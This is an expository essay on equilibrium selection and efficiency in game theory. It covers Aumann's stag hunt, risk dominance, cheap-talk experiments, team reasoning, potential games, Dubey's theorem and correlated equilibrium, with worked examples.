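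Its appeal is clearest in the Hi-Lo game. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Choosing High seems obviously right, and *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (Pulford, Colman and Lawrence, 2014) cites an experiment in which more than 96 percent of players coordinated on it. Yet the paper points out that the standard assumptions do not yield this choice. Each player has a reason to choose High only if the other does, which is the same circularity that Gilbert described for heads or tails.

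Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, argue that players cannot justify choosing High by assigning probability ½ to each of the other player's choices on the grounds that nothing in the assumptions favours either. These probabilities give High an expected payoff of 1 and Low an expected payoff of ½. But if this reasoning were valid, they argue, both players would know that it was, and each would expect the other to choose High with certainty, which contradicts the initial probability of ½.

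Harsanyi and Selten dealt with the problem by making payoff dominance an axiom of rationality. The axiom is harder to defend in a game that Robert Aumann discussed in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990).

| Aumann's game | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| D | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Theorists call games of this kind stag hunts, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. C/C and D/D are both equilibria, and C/C is better for both players. But C is dangerous. If player 2 chooses C with probability $p$, player 1 expects $9p$ from C and $8p + 7(1-p) = 7 + p$ from D. C is at least as good only if

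$$9p \ge 7 + p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \ge \tfrac{7}{8}.$$

A player who is 85 percent confident of the other's cooperation should still choose D.

Harsanyi and Selten's second criterion, risk dominance, takes this danger into account. Van Damme gives a simple test for games with two players and two strategies each. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. At C/C each player would lose 1 by deviating, so the product is 1. At D/D each would lose 7, so the product is 49, and D/D is risk dominant.

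Harsanyi and Selten derived the test from axioms, one of which requires the ranking to stay the same whenever the players' best responses stay the same. Payoff dominance does not satisfy this axiom. Subtracting 8 from each player's payoff in Aumann's game whenever the other player chooses C cannot change a player's best response to any belief, because the subtraction depends only on what the other player does.

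| Aumann's game after the subtraction | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 7, 7 |

C is still worth choosing only if the other player chooses it with probability at least ⅞, but D/D is now the better equilibrium for both. Payoff dominance therefore selects C in the first table and D in the second, even though a player who cares only about their own payoff and has the same beliefs about the other player faces the same decision in both. This seems to me the clearest evidence that the principle goes beyond individual rationality. It depends on how much each player benefits from the other's choice, which no individual can affect by choosing a best response.

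Risk dominance also has a justification from individual reasoning. Van Damme describes work with Hans Carlsson (1993) on a stag hunt in which players observe the payoffs with a slight error. Two players who both take the risky option get 4 each, and a player who takes it alone gets 0. The safe option pays $x$, plus 1 if the other player takes the risk. When $x$ is below 0, the risky option is best whatever the other player does, and when $x$ is above 3, the safe option is. If a player observes a value just below 3, the other player may well have observed a value above 3 and chosen the safe option, so it is better to play safe too. The same reasoning then applies at slightly lower values. Similar reasoning favours the risky option at values just above 0, and then at slightly higher ones.

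The two chains of reasoning meet where a player thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option. The risky option then has an expected payoff of 2 and the safe one $x + \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the boundary is at $x = 1.5$. When $x$ is between 1.5 and 3, both players choose the safe option and forgo a better equilibrium, because neither can rule out that doubts, or doubts about doubts, will make the other cautious. If the payoffs were common knowledge, this reasoning could not start, and both equilibria would remain.

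### Whether a promise helps

Aumann argued that talking before the game above cannot help the players avoid this danger. Suppose player 1 promises to choose C. If player 1 intends C, player 1 wants player 2 to choose C, since that gives player 1 a payoff of 9 instead of 0. But if player 1 intends D, player 1 still wants player 2 to choose C, since that gives 8 instead of 7. Player 1 would make the same promise with either intention, so player 2 learns nothing from it. In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, a person who is going to the concert wants the other to come too, and has no reason to announce the football match.

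Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin (1996) accepted that Aumann's argument has force but suspected that talk would work anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, gives the reasoning for their view. If player 1 expects player 2 to believe the promise, player 1 does best to keep it, because doing so yields 9 rather than 8. Belief in the promise would therefore be self-fulfilling, and so would disbelief. Farrell had earlier suggested that Aumann's argument is compelling if player 1 decides what to do before choosing the message, but less clear if the message comes first.

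Charness tested these views in Barcelona with 252 participants, mostly students, who played ten rounds and changed partners between rounds. In one treatment, one member of each pair sent a written message announcing an intended choice, and then both chose. Charness used three sets of payoffs, including those of Aumann's game multiplied by ten. With those payoffs, both players chose C in 86 percent of pairs when one had sent a message, compared with 17 percent in sessions without messages.

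The messages were evidently informative, but in Aumann's version they were only just reliable enough to act on. Of the 89 senders who promised C, 79 kept the promise. That is just under 89 percent, and C is the receiver's better choice only if more than 87.5 percent do. If two more senders had broken their word, receivers would have done better, on average, to ignore the promises.

The results also supported Farrell's point about timing, since behaviour came much closer to Aumann's prediction when senders had to record their choice before writing the message. Writing a promise down was not enough to make participants keep it. In a version with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, 79 percent of senders announced the cooperative choice, but they kept that promise only about one time in eight.

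Another experiment found a weaker effect. Charness reports that Clark and colleagues (1997) let both players send messages in a game where C again requires a probability of ⅞. Participants announced C 81 percent of the time but chose it only 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without communication. Even after both had announced C, they chose it only half the time.

By then Harsanyi had changed his mind. In 1988 he and Selten had given payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, but they discussed Aumann's argument in a postscript and conceded that talk alone might not help. They wrote that, in general, players would reach the better equilibrium only if "payoff dominance is part of the rationality concept they are using". In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) proposed a theory that does not use payoff dominance. It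 measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy and selects the equilibrium that these incentives make most probable. Harsanyi credited further reflection on Aumann's arguments for the change.

### Reasoning as a team

Pulford and colleagues think Harsanyi was right to abandon the axiom, because it describes successful coordination without explaining it. Theories of team reasoning, which Sugden and Bacharach developed and Colman and colleagues review, offer a rival defence of the principle. In these theories, a player in a game like Hi-Lo starts from the group's aims instead of their own, finds the profile that is best for the group, and does their part in it. If we measure the group's payoff by the sum of the players' payoffs, C/C yields 18 in Aumann's game, more than any other cell, so a team reasoner chooses C.

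This breaks the circle in Hi-Lo, because a team reasoner evaluates whole profiles and does not need to predict the other's choice before ranking them. It does require confidence that the other player reasons the same way. In Bacharach's version, each player is a team reasoner with a commonly known probability $\omega$. Suppose that in Aumann's game those who do not reason as a team choose D. If team reasoners choose C, the expected total payoff is

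$$18\omega^2 + 16\omega(1-\omega) + 14(1-\omega)^2,$$

compared with 14 if everyone chooses D. The first is larger only when $\omega$ is above ¾. So team reasoning also recommends the inefficient equilibrium when team reasoners are too rare, though it asks for less assurance than the ⅞ an individual needs.

Colman and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. In standard theory, a player's payoffs already reflect everything the player cares about, including the other player's welfare, so it is unclear what team reasoning adds. Treating team reasoners as individuals who care about the total doesn't help, because in Hi-Lo this would replace the payoffs of 2 and 1 with 4 and 2 and leave the same problem. Team reasoning changes the unit that chooses from the individual to the team, which means giving up the assumption that each player does what is best given their own preferences. It also supports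 outcomes that payoff dominance does not, such as Deny/Deny in the prisoner's dilemma, which has the highest total but is not an equilibrium.

With more than two players, the outcome also depends on who counts as the team. In an example of van Damme's, player 3 can end the game at once, which gives everyone 1, or let players 1 and 2 choose between two plans. If both choose the first plan, all three players get 2. If both choose the second, they get 3 each and player 3 gets nothing. If they choose differently, nobody gets anything. The equilibrium in which everyone gets 2 is better for all three than the one in which player 3 ends the game. But once player 3 lets them choose, players 1 and 2 can do better as a team of two by choosing the second plan. A player 3 who foresees this ends the game, and all three get 1.

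### What people do in coordination games

The experiments bear on individual rationality because a player's best choice in a stag hunt depends on what other people are likely to do. In *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021) combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one that varied the payoffs more systematically. People chose the efficient strategy more often when it was also risk dominant, but behaviour still varied a good deal. In the 2020 version of the article, they concluded that risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for efficient play. The efficient strategy's basin of attraction is a finer measure and predicts play better. It is the highest probability of the other player choosing the safe strategy at which the efficient one is still a best response. In Aumann's game it is ⅛, and Dal Bó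 and colleagues found that people choose the efficient strategy more often as it grows.

Experience also affects what players choose. Colman and colleagues report that 79 percent of players chose C in a stag hunt run by Colman and Stirk in 1998. In Charness's sessions without messages, which covered all three versions of the payoffs, the share choosing C fell from between 55 and 60 percent in the first two rounds to between 35 and 40 percent in the last two. Some groups cooperated at a high rate throughout, while others quickly settled on D.

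Efficiency is harder to reach in larger groups. Suppose the risky option gives each player 1 if everyone takes it and 0 otherwise, while the safe option always gives $x$. If each other player independently takes the risk with probability 0.9, then in a pair the risk is worth taking whenever $x$ is below 0.9. In a group of fifteen, the chance that all fourteen others take it is about 0.23, so the risk is worth taking only if $x$ is below that.

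In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had participants repeatedly choose a level of effort without communicating. Each participant's benefit depended on the lowest effort in the group. According to Charness, small groups with fixed membership converged on the equilibrium that was best for everyone, while large groups did not. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributed the regularities to the players' uncertainty about each other's strategies and noted that the usual refinements of Nash equilibrium do not explain them.

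Colman and colleagues studied how people reason in games where rival theories predict different choices. They left out common-interest games, where one outcome is best for everyone, because the theories they compared would all have predicted the same choice. Sixty-eight participants at the University of Leicester made one choice in each of twelve games with three or four strategies per player, and learned nothing about the results until the end. In the four-strategy games, 46 percent of choices matched the simplest theory, in which a player picks the best response to an opponent assumed to choose at random. Team reasoning matched 27 percent, hardly more than the 25 percent that random choice would produce. Asked for their reasons, 79 percent of participants reported using more than one kind of reasoning in the same game. A second experiment with 59 participants gave very similar results.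 These results give modest support to team reasoning, though the conflict between the players' interests in these games may have discouraged it.

In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) had more than 600 people play a three-round game in pairs. In each round, each player first decided whether to invest 15 points to raise the value of teamwork for the rest of the game, and then chose between a team task and a safe individual task. At the start, the team task paid 87 each if both chose it and 17 to someone who chose it alone, while the individual task always paid 73. Most pairs coordinated on the team task, but only 43 percent achieved full efficiency, because many invested too little.

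Players underinvest for a different reason than they play cautiously in Aumann's game. Suppose an investment in the last round costs the investor 15 points and raises the value of teamwork by 10 points for each player. The pair gains 5 points but the investor loses 5, so even a player who is certain that the other will choose the team task does better not to invest. Gill and colleagues note that the three-round game also has an efficient equilibrium, in which players punish a failure to invest by abandoning the team task. Their participants invested more when each investment was worth more, but overall they behaved more like players in the equilibrium without such punishments, where each player weighs the cost of investing against their own share of the benefit.

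## In which games does ordinary best response give both properties?

In the investment game, players who choose a best response ignore what their investment adds to the other player's return, so they invest too little. The same can happen in any game where players hold each other's strategies fixed and maximise their own payoffs. In some games, though, ignoring these effects does no harm, and in a few of these, best responses alone lead to outcomes that are efficient and essentially unique.

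### Opposed interests

Two-person zero-sum games are the classic case. Let $u$ be player 1's payoff and $-u$ player 2's, and suppose that $(s_1, s_2)$ and $(t_1, t_2)$ are both equilibria, pure or mixed. Then

$$u(s_1, s_2) \ge u(t_1, s_2) \ge u(t_1, t_2).$$

The first inequality holds because $s_1$ is a best response to $s_2$. The second holds because $t_2$ is player 2's best response to $t_1$, which means that it makes player 1's payoff as small as possible. Exchanging the two equilibria gives

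$$u(t_1, t_2) \ge u(s_1, t_2) \ge u(s_1, s_2).$$

All four numbers therefore equal the same value $v$, so the equilibria are essentially unique. They are also interchangeable. The combination $(t_1, s_2)$ pays player 1 exactly $v$. Player 1 cannot get more than $v$ against $s_2$, and player 2 cannot push player 1 below $v$ against $t_1$, so neither gains by switching.

Efficiency comes free, because every profile in a zero-sum game is efficient, blunders included.

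The proof works only for two-player games. Suppose a third player joins the battle of the sexes, makes no choice, and loses whatever the other two gain. The payoffs then sum to zero in every cell, so every outcome is efficient. But the football match and the concert are both still equilibria, with different payoffs of (2, 3, −5) and (3, 2, −5).

A two-person game is strictly competitive if, whenever one player prefers profile x to profile y, the other prefers y to x. The proof above also applies to these games, since player 2's best response is still whatever is worst for player 1. But the players' preferences must be opposed over mixed profiles as well as pure ones.

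| Opposed rankings of the cells | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Middle | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Down | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |

The players rank the three possible outcomes in opposite orders. Middle is never a best response, so the game reduces to a version of matching pennies. In the only equilibrium, player 1 mixes Up and Down evenly and player 2 mixes Left and Right evenly, giving each an expected payoff of 1.5. Both would still be better off at Middle/Right, because each prefers a sure 2 to an even chance of 3 or 0.

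When the definition of a strictly competitive game covers mixed profiles, it includes little beyond zero-sum games. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved in 2009 that every such game is a zero-sum game in which one player's payoffs have been rescaled or shifted by a constant.

### Shared interests

Games in which all players have the same payoff function are at the other extreme. If such a game is finite, some outcome has the highest payoff. No player can gain by deviating from it, so it is an equilibrium. It is also efficient, and any other efficient outcome gives the same payoff.

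However, best response does not exclude the inefficient equilibria. In Hi-Lo, Low/Low is also an equilibrium, and so is the mixed profile in which each player chooses High with probability ⅓ and has an expected payoff of only ⅔. Payoff dominance would exclude both, but it is an additional principle. Identical interests guarantee that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that every equilibrium is efficient or that there is only one.

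Potential games are a wider class that looks as if it should inherit this guarantee. In a potential game, when one player switches strategy alone, a single function $\phi$ of the strategy profile rises or falls by exactly as much as that player's payoff. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) cites Monderer and Shapley's result that such a game has the same equilibria as the game in which every player receives $\phi$.

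The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game. Confessing saves a suspect one year whatever the other does, so the potential $\phi$ can be the number of suspects who confess. The suspects act as if they had a common interest in confessing, and $\phi$ is highest at Confess/Confess, the inefficient equilibrium. The potential includes each choice's effect on the person who makes it but not its effect on anyone else.

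### The part of a payoff that best responses ignore

One can write the omitted part out. Let $c_i$ be 1 if suspect $i$ confesses and 0 otherwise. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are then

$$u_1 = -1 + c_1 - 4c_2, \qquad u_2 = -1 + c_2 - 4c_1.$$

Player 1 controls only $c_1$, so the term $-4c_2$ does not affect player 1's best response. Candogan and colleagues call the part of a payoff that depends only on the others' strategies its nonstrategic component. Changing this component does not change the equilibria, as with the subtraction in Aumann's game, but it can change which outcomes are Pareto efficient, because efficiency depends on the whole payoff.

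Now add 4 to each suspect's payoff whenever the other confesses.

| Prisoner's dilemma after the addition | Deny | Confess |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Confess | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Confessing is still better than denying by exactly 1 in every case, but Confess/Confess now gives both players the highest payoff in the table and is the only efficient cell. If we replace the 4 in the original formula with a harm $k \ge 0$, mutual confession gives each suspect $-k$ and mutual denial gives each $-1$. The equilibrium is efficient when $k$ is at most 1 and inefficient when $k$ is larger, although the suspects' incentives are the same in both cases.

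Candogan and colleagues prove a general version. If a finite game has at least one pure equilibrium, one can change only its nonstrategic component so that the pure equilibria become exactly the efficient cells. The condition is needed because a finite table always has an efficient cell. The construction first shifts payoffs so that every player gets 0 at every pure equilibrium. It then subtracts a large constant from a player's payoffs wherever the other players' strategies are not part of any pure equilibrium, which leaves at least one player below 0 in every other cell.

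In the battle of the sexes, the first step is enough. We subtract 2 from player 1's payoffs when player 2 chooses Left and 3 when player 2 chooses Right. We also subtract 3 from player 2's payoffs when player 1 chooses Up and 2 when player 1 chooses Down.

| Battle of the sexes after the subtraction | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0 | −3, −3 |
| Down | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The players no longer disagree over football and the concert, and the two pure equilibria are now essentially unique as well as efficient. Yet the players' incentives are the same as before, and they find it just as hard to meet. So best responses alone do not settle whether equilibrium payoffs are unique or efficient. They do settle whether equilibria are interchangeable, because that depends only on which profiles are equilibria. Deriving efficiency from best responses requires restricting the payoffs so that the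 part best responses ignore is tied to the rest.

### How common is inefficiency?

Without such a restriction, equilibria in games with smoothly varying payoffs are usually inefficient. *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (Dubey, working paper 1983, journal article 1986) shows that when payoff functions are twice continuously differentiable, a game generically has finitely many equilibria, and at any efficient equilibrium at least one player is at a corner of their strategy set. "Generically" means for an open and dense set of games. A small enough change in payoffs cannot take a game out of this set, and an arbitrarily small change can bring any other game into it.

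When two players each choose one number, an equilibrium away from the corners is usually not Pareto efficient. A small change in a player's own number has no first-order effect on that player's payoff, since otherwise the player could gain by changing it. A small change in the other player's number usually does. If both players move slightly in the direction that helps the other, each therefore gains more from the other's move than they lose from their own. The exception is a game in which one of these cross-effects is exactly zero, a coincidence that a slight change in payoffs removes.

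Dubey illustrates the theorem with an example due to Rogawski, which can be pictured as a game between two flatmates. The first sets the heating and the second sets the lighting, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and each loses the squared distance between the result and their ideal. Suppose the first wants both at 0.2 and the second wants both at 0.8. In equilibrium the heating is at 0.2 and the lighting at 0.8, and each loses 0.36. If both chose 0.5, each would lose 0.18. The equilibrium would be efficient only if they agreed about the heating or about the lighting.

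Corners matter because a player there may be unable to move in the direction that would help. If both flatmates want more heat and more light than the equipment can deliver, both choose 1. This outcome is best for both, and small changes in their tastes don't alter it.

In a finite game with mixed strategies, the corners are the pure strategies. Dubey's theorem therefore implies that equilibria in which everyone randomises, such as the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes, are generically inefficient, but it allows pure equilibria to be efficient. Matching pennies is an exception because it is zero-sum. If player 1's payoff at Up/Left rises from 1 to 1.01, both players can gain by moving slightly towards Up and Left together, but their combined gain is less than 0.01. The theorem shows that inefficiency is common but puts no lower limit on its size. Being exceptional does not make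 zero-sum games less important, since the rules of many contests make them exactly zero-sum.

Joel Cohen's *Cooperation and self-interest* (1998) studies how often pure equilibria are inefficient in finite games with random payoffs. Each payoff is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the players see all the payoffs before choosing simultaneously. Cohen counts cooperation as advantageous when an equilibrium is Pareto inefficient.

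The two-player case allows a direct calculation for pure equilibria, with efficiency judged among the cells of the table. With two strategies each, only the diagonally opposite cell can be better for both players, because moving along a row or column from an equilibrium makes somebody worse off. For the opposite cell to be better for player 1, its payoff must be the highest of three independent draws, which has probability ⅓. The same holds for player 2, so a pure equilibrium is inefficient with probability 1/9, or about 11 percent. With three strategies each the figure is about 20 percent, because four cells could now be better for both. As the number of strategies grows, it approaches

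$$1 - \int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-x}}{1+x}\,dx \approx 0.40.$$

More strategies also make a single pure equilibrium less likely. *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* cites earlier results showing that in large random games of this kind, the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the probability of at least one tends to about 63 percent and the probability of exactly one to about 37 percent.

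Each player can rank the four cells of a two-by-two game in 24 ways, which makes 576 pairs of rankings. In 432 of them there is exactly one pure equilibrium, and in 404 of those it is efficient among the four cells. So best response gives both properties in about 70 percent of two-by-two games whose rankings are drawn independently at random. That is more than the prominence of the prisoner's dilemma might suggest, but independent draws rule out any systematic link between what helps one player and what hurts the other. The figures measure how often inefficiency arises by accident, whereas in the investment game it follows from the structure of the benefits.

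### When players care about each other's payoffs

Ray and Vohra (2018), in *Games of Love and Hate*, found a restriction on payoffs that makes every equilibrium efficient. In their games, a player's payoff depends on the player's own action $x_i$ and on the payoffs of the others:

$$u_i = f_i(x_i, u_{-i}).$$

In these games, other players' actions affect a player only through their payoffs. Sympathy and envy can create this kind of dependence, but it can also arise without such feelings. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, firms decide whether to replace a cottage technique with a factory. A firm's profit raises national income, which raises demand for every other firm's product, so the firm affects the others only through its profit.

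Because the payoffs depend on one another, Ray and Vohra require each $f_i$ to be continuous in the others' payoffs and the system of equations to be coherent. Coherence means that feedback between payoffs does not grow without bound and that every profile of actions leads to exactly one set of payoffs. With three or more players, coherence must also hold for the remaining players when some players' payoffs are fixed. Under these conditions every equilibrium is Pareto efficient, whether the players love each other, hate each other or do some of both.

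A linear example from Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, makes it easier to see why. Let

$$u_1 = f(x) + a u_2, \qquad u_2 = g(y) + b u_1, \qquad ab < 1,$$

where player 1 chooses $x$ and player 2 chooses $y$. Positive $a$ means that player 1 wishes player 2 well, and negative $a$ means the opposite. Solving for player 1's payoff gives

$$u_1 = \frac{f(x) + a\,g(y)}{1 - ab}.$$

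Because $1 - ab$ is positive, player 1 should maximize $f(x)$ whatever player 2 does, and player 2 should likewise maximize $g(y)$. Every equilibrium consists of dominant strategies, and all equilibria give the same payoffs.

To check efficiency, suppose other actions changed the payoffs by $d_1 \ge 0$ and $d_2 \ge 0$. They cannot raise $f$ or $g$, which are already at their maximum, so each player can gain only through the other's gain, and therefore $d_1 \le a d_2$ and $d_2 \le b d_1$. If $a$ or $b$ is zero or negative, both changes must be zero. If both are positive, then $d_1 \le ab\,d_1$, which is possible only if $d_1 = 0$, and then $d_2 = 0$. So no other actions make one player better off without harming the other.

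Ray and Vohra's general proof starts from the same idea. They show that in a coherent game, a player gains from a deviation exactly when the player would gain if the others' payoffs stayed fixed. So at an equilibrium, nobody gains directly from a joint change of actions, and a Pareto improvement would have to consist entirely of players doing better because others do better. They rule out such self-supporting gains by fixing some players' payoffs and reducing the game step by step until only one player remains, with no others to respond to.

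The prisoner's dilemma shows what the conditions exclude. Player 2's payoff and player 1's own choice together reveal what player 2 did, so one can eliminate $c_2$ from player 1's payoff and get

$$u_1 = -5 - 15c_1 - 4u_2.$$

This is the linear model with $a = b = -4$, so $ab = 16$ and the condition fails. If player 2's payoff stayed fixed, confessing would lower player 1's payoff by 15. But confessing also lowers player 2's payoff by 4, which adds 16 to player 1's payoff when the game is written this way, for a net gain of 1. With a harm of $k$ in place of 4, $ab = k^2$, which is below 1 exactly when $k$ is. Apart from the borderline case $k = 1$, these are the cases in which mutual confession is efficient.

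Another choice of $f_i$ would not help in the dilemma. Suppose a continuous and coherent function, the same for both suspects, reproduced the table. Neither suspect gains by switching alone from Confess/Confess to Deny, so neither would gain if the other's payoff were fixed at −4, which means $f(\text{Deny}, -4) \le -4$. For very low values of $u$, the bound on feedback makes $f(\text{Deny}, u)$ greater than $u$. By continuity there is some $e \le -4$ with $f(\text{Deny}, e) = e$. Mutual denial would then be consistent with payoffs of $(e, e)$ as well as (−1, −1), which contradicts coherence. Ray and Vohra show that functions with a jump can satisfy coherence in a prisoner's dilemma, so the theorem needs continuity.

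The restriction to payoffs also leaves out much ordinary altruism. Heifetz and colleagues cite Kenneth Arrow's three-person gift-giving game, where equilibria can be inefficient. A gift changes what the recipient has, so the giver's action affects the recipient directly. If two people care about the same third person, each one's gift also benefits the other donor, but neither takes that into account. Ray and Vohra do not argue that their class of games is common, and Heifetz and colleagues describe it as non-generic, unlike the games covered by Dubey's theorem.

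### Equilibria that players can learn

Another approach is to allow all payoffs and discard equilibria that players would not reach. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) considers players who repeat a game and adjust their strategies to improve their own payoffs, without knowing the others' payoffs or how the others learn.

Two familiar games show how learning can bear on efficiency. Let $p$ be the probability of Up and $q$ the probability of Left. Measure each player's payoff by what the player gains compared with keeping their equilibrium strategy while the other plays as they actually do. This removes the nonstrategic part. In the battle of the sexes, the measure is the same for both players:

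$$4\left(p - \tfrac14\right)\left(q - \tfrac34\right).$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both slightly above their equilibrium values, both players gain, and each has a reason to increase their own probability further. As they learn, they move away from the mixed equilibrium and towards the football match. In matching pennies, the measure is $4(p - \tfrac12)(q - \tfrac12)$ for player 1 and the negative of that for player 2. No joint change helps both players, and their strategies circle the equilibrium without being driven away from it.

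So and Ma generalise the contrast to any number of players and strategies. Their matrix $J$ contains the effects of each player's strategy on the others' incentives. Different ways of adjusting are represented by matrices $H$, which are positive definite and have a separate block for each player. A mixed equilibrium is uniformly stable if all eigenvalues of $H^{-1}J$ are purely imaginary for every such $H$. Imaginary eigenvalues correspond to circling the equilibrium, and eigenvalues with a positive real part to moving away from it. No player's strategy affects that player's own incentives, so the eigenvalues always sum to zero, and an equilibrium that attracts in one direction must repel in another.

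So and Ma prove that a fully mixed equilibrium is locally "strategically Pareto optimal" if uniform stability holds throughout a neighbourhood of it. This means that, once the nonstrategic part of each payoff is removed, no nearby profile makes every player strictly better off. They also show that players converge to a close approximation of such an equilibrium if they start near it and each round take a small enough step towards a smoothed best response, which favours better strategies without always choosing the best. If the equilibrium itself is not uniformly stable, some learning rules of this type never settle there.

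With three or more players, efficiency requires stability in a whole neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but convergence is known to imply stability only at the equilibrium itself. With two players, $J$ is the same everywhere, so the two conditions are equivalent.

The larger qualification is that an equilibrium can be "strategically" efficient by So and Ma's test but inefficient in the players' actual payoffs. Suppose that in matching pennies, the row player gets an extra 3 whenever the column player chooses Left, and the column player gets an extra 3 whenever the row player chooses Up. Learning proceeds exactly as before, and the mixed equilibrium is still stable and still passes the test. But it gives each player 1.5, while Up/Left gives them 4 and 2.

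The theorem does not apply to strict equilibria, in which each player would lose by switching, and learning can settle on a strict equilibrium that is inefficient. Confess/Confess is strict, and suspects who repeatedly adjust towards what gives them a better payoff end up there. It would also pass the test of strategic Pareto optimality, because the test excludes the part of the payoff containing the four years that each suspect's confession adds to the other's sentence.

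## Can one solution concept meet both requirements in every game?

If nothing else is required, one rule can satisfy efficiency and uniqueness in every game. The rule selects the profiles that give player 1 the highest payoff, keeps those that are best for player 2, and continues through the list of players. Each player gets the same payoff in all the selected profiles. These profiles are also efficient, because any other profile that gives one player more gives less to someone earlier in the list. In the battle of the sexes, this rule selects the concert. In the prisoner's dilemma, it selects the profile in which player 1 goes free and player 2 serves five years in prison, although player 2 would serve only four by confessing.

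This is a poor theory of rational play because it favours player 1 for no reason and requires player 2 to choose a strategy that is worse for player 2 than another, whatever player 1 does. Conflicts arise when a theory must also prescribe best responses, treat the players alike, or give coherent answers across related games.

### Two small conflicts

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is inefficient, so no rule can select an outcome that is both an equilibrium and efficient. Weakening the best-response requirement does not help much. Even if we require only that each suspect confess with some positive probability, no efficient profile qualifies. If both probabilities fall by the same small amount $\delta$, each suspect loses $\delta$ by confessing less often and gains $4\delta$ because the other does too. Both are better off, so in an efficient profile at least one suspect must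 deny for certain.

In the battle of the sexes, efficiency conflicts with equal treatment. The game looks the same to both players if we describe the strategies as "my favourite event" and "the other's favourite event". A rule that treats the players alike and picks one profile must therefore have both choose their favourite with the same probability. Neither pure equilibrium does this, because in each one a player goes to the other's favourite event. The mixed equilibrium does, with each player choosing their favourite (Down for player 1, Left for player 2) with probability ¾. But the players then meet with a probability of only ⅜, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5, which is less than either would get in either pure equilibrium.

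Dropping the equilibrium requirement hardly improves this. If each independently chooses their favourite with probability $r$, each expects

$$5r(1-r) + r^2 = 5r - 4r^2,$$

which is at most about 1.56, at $r = \tfrac58$. Equal treatment and independent choice are enough to rule out an efficient outcome here.

### Shared signals

The two people could toss a coin that both can see, and go to the football match on heads and the concert on tails. Each then has an expected payoff of 2.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because the plan has them play an equilibrium whichever way it lands. The plan treats them alike, and it is efficient because no cell has a total payoff above 5.

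The coin toss is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Aumann introduced in 1974. Suppose a mediator draws a profile $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and privately tells each player their own part. The distribution $p$ is a correlated equilibrium if following the recommendation is always a best response when the others follow theirs. Formally, for every player $i$, every recommended strategy $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$,

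$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\big] \ge 0.$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which one player's recommendation reveals nothing about the others'.

Private signals can do more than a public coin. Suppose two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends.

| Bridge game | Wait | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

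A fair coin toss between the two pure equilibria, in which one driver waits and the other goes, gives each driver an expected payoff of 4.5. Suppose instead that a mediator picks one of the three cells other than Go/Go with equal probability and tells each driver only their own move. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait, so going gives 7 and waiting gives 6. A driver told to wait thinks the other is equally likely to wait or go, so waiting gives 4 and going gives 3.5. Both drivers therefore follow their instructions, and each expects 5, which is more than they could both get from any lottery over the game's Nash equilibria. Van Damme credits Moulin and Vial (1978) with an example of this effect.

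Wait/Wait would still be better for both drivers, with 6 each. But if the mediator recommended it too often, a driver told to wait would expect the other to wait as well, and would go. The mediator can therefore recommend it at most half the time, which limits the drivers' average payoff to 5.25. In the prisoner's dilemma, signals do not help. A suspect who is told to deny gains by confessing, whatever the signal reveals about the other suspect, so the only correlated equilibrium is Confess/Confess.

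Signals also make it harder to satisfy uniqueness. In the battle of the sexes, players can coordinate with a biased coin as well as a fair one, so the possible payoffs include every point on the line from (2, 3) to (3, 2). Aumann showed in 1987 that players with a common prior and common knowledge of their rationality will produce some correlated equilibrium, but his result does not determine which one. If the players can both observe a coin toss, requiring both equal treatment and efficiency would select a fair coin.

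### Coherence across games

Other conflicts appear only when we compare the profiles a rule selects in different games. Let $\varphi(G)$ be the set of profiles that a rule selects in the game $G$. For a profile $s$ and a group of players $C$, let $G^{C,s}$ be the reduced game that $C$ plays when everyone else has committed to their part of $s$. Peleg and Tijs (1996), in *The Consistency Principle for Games in Strategic Forms*, derived Nash equilibrium from three axioms. One-person rationality requires the rule to select exactly the payoff-maximising strategies when there is only one player. Consistency requires that if $s \in \varphi(G)$, then $s_C \in \varphi(G^{C,s})$ for every non-empty group $C$. Converse consistency requires that if $s_C \in \varphi(G^{C,s})$ for every smaller non-empty group $C$, then $s \in \varphi(G)$.

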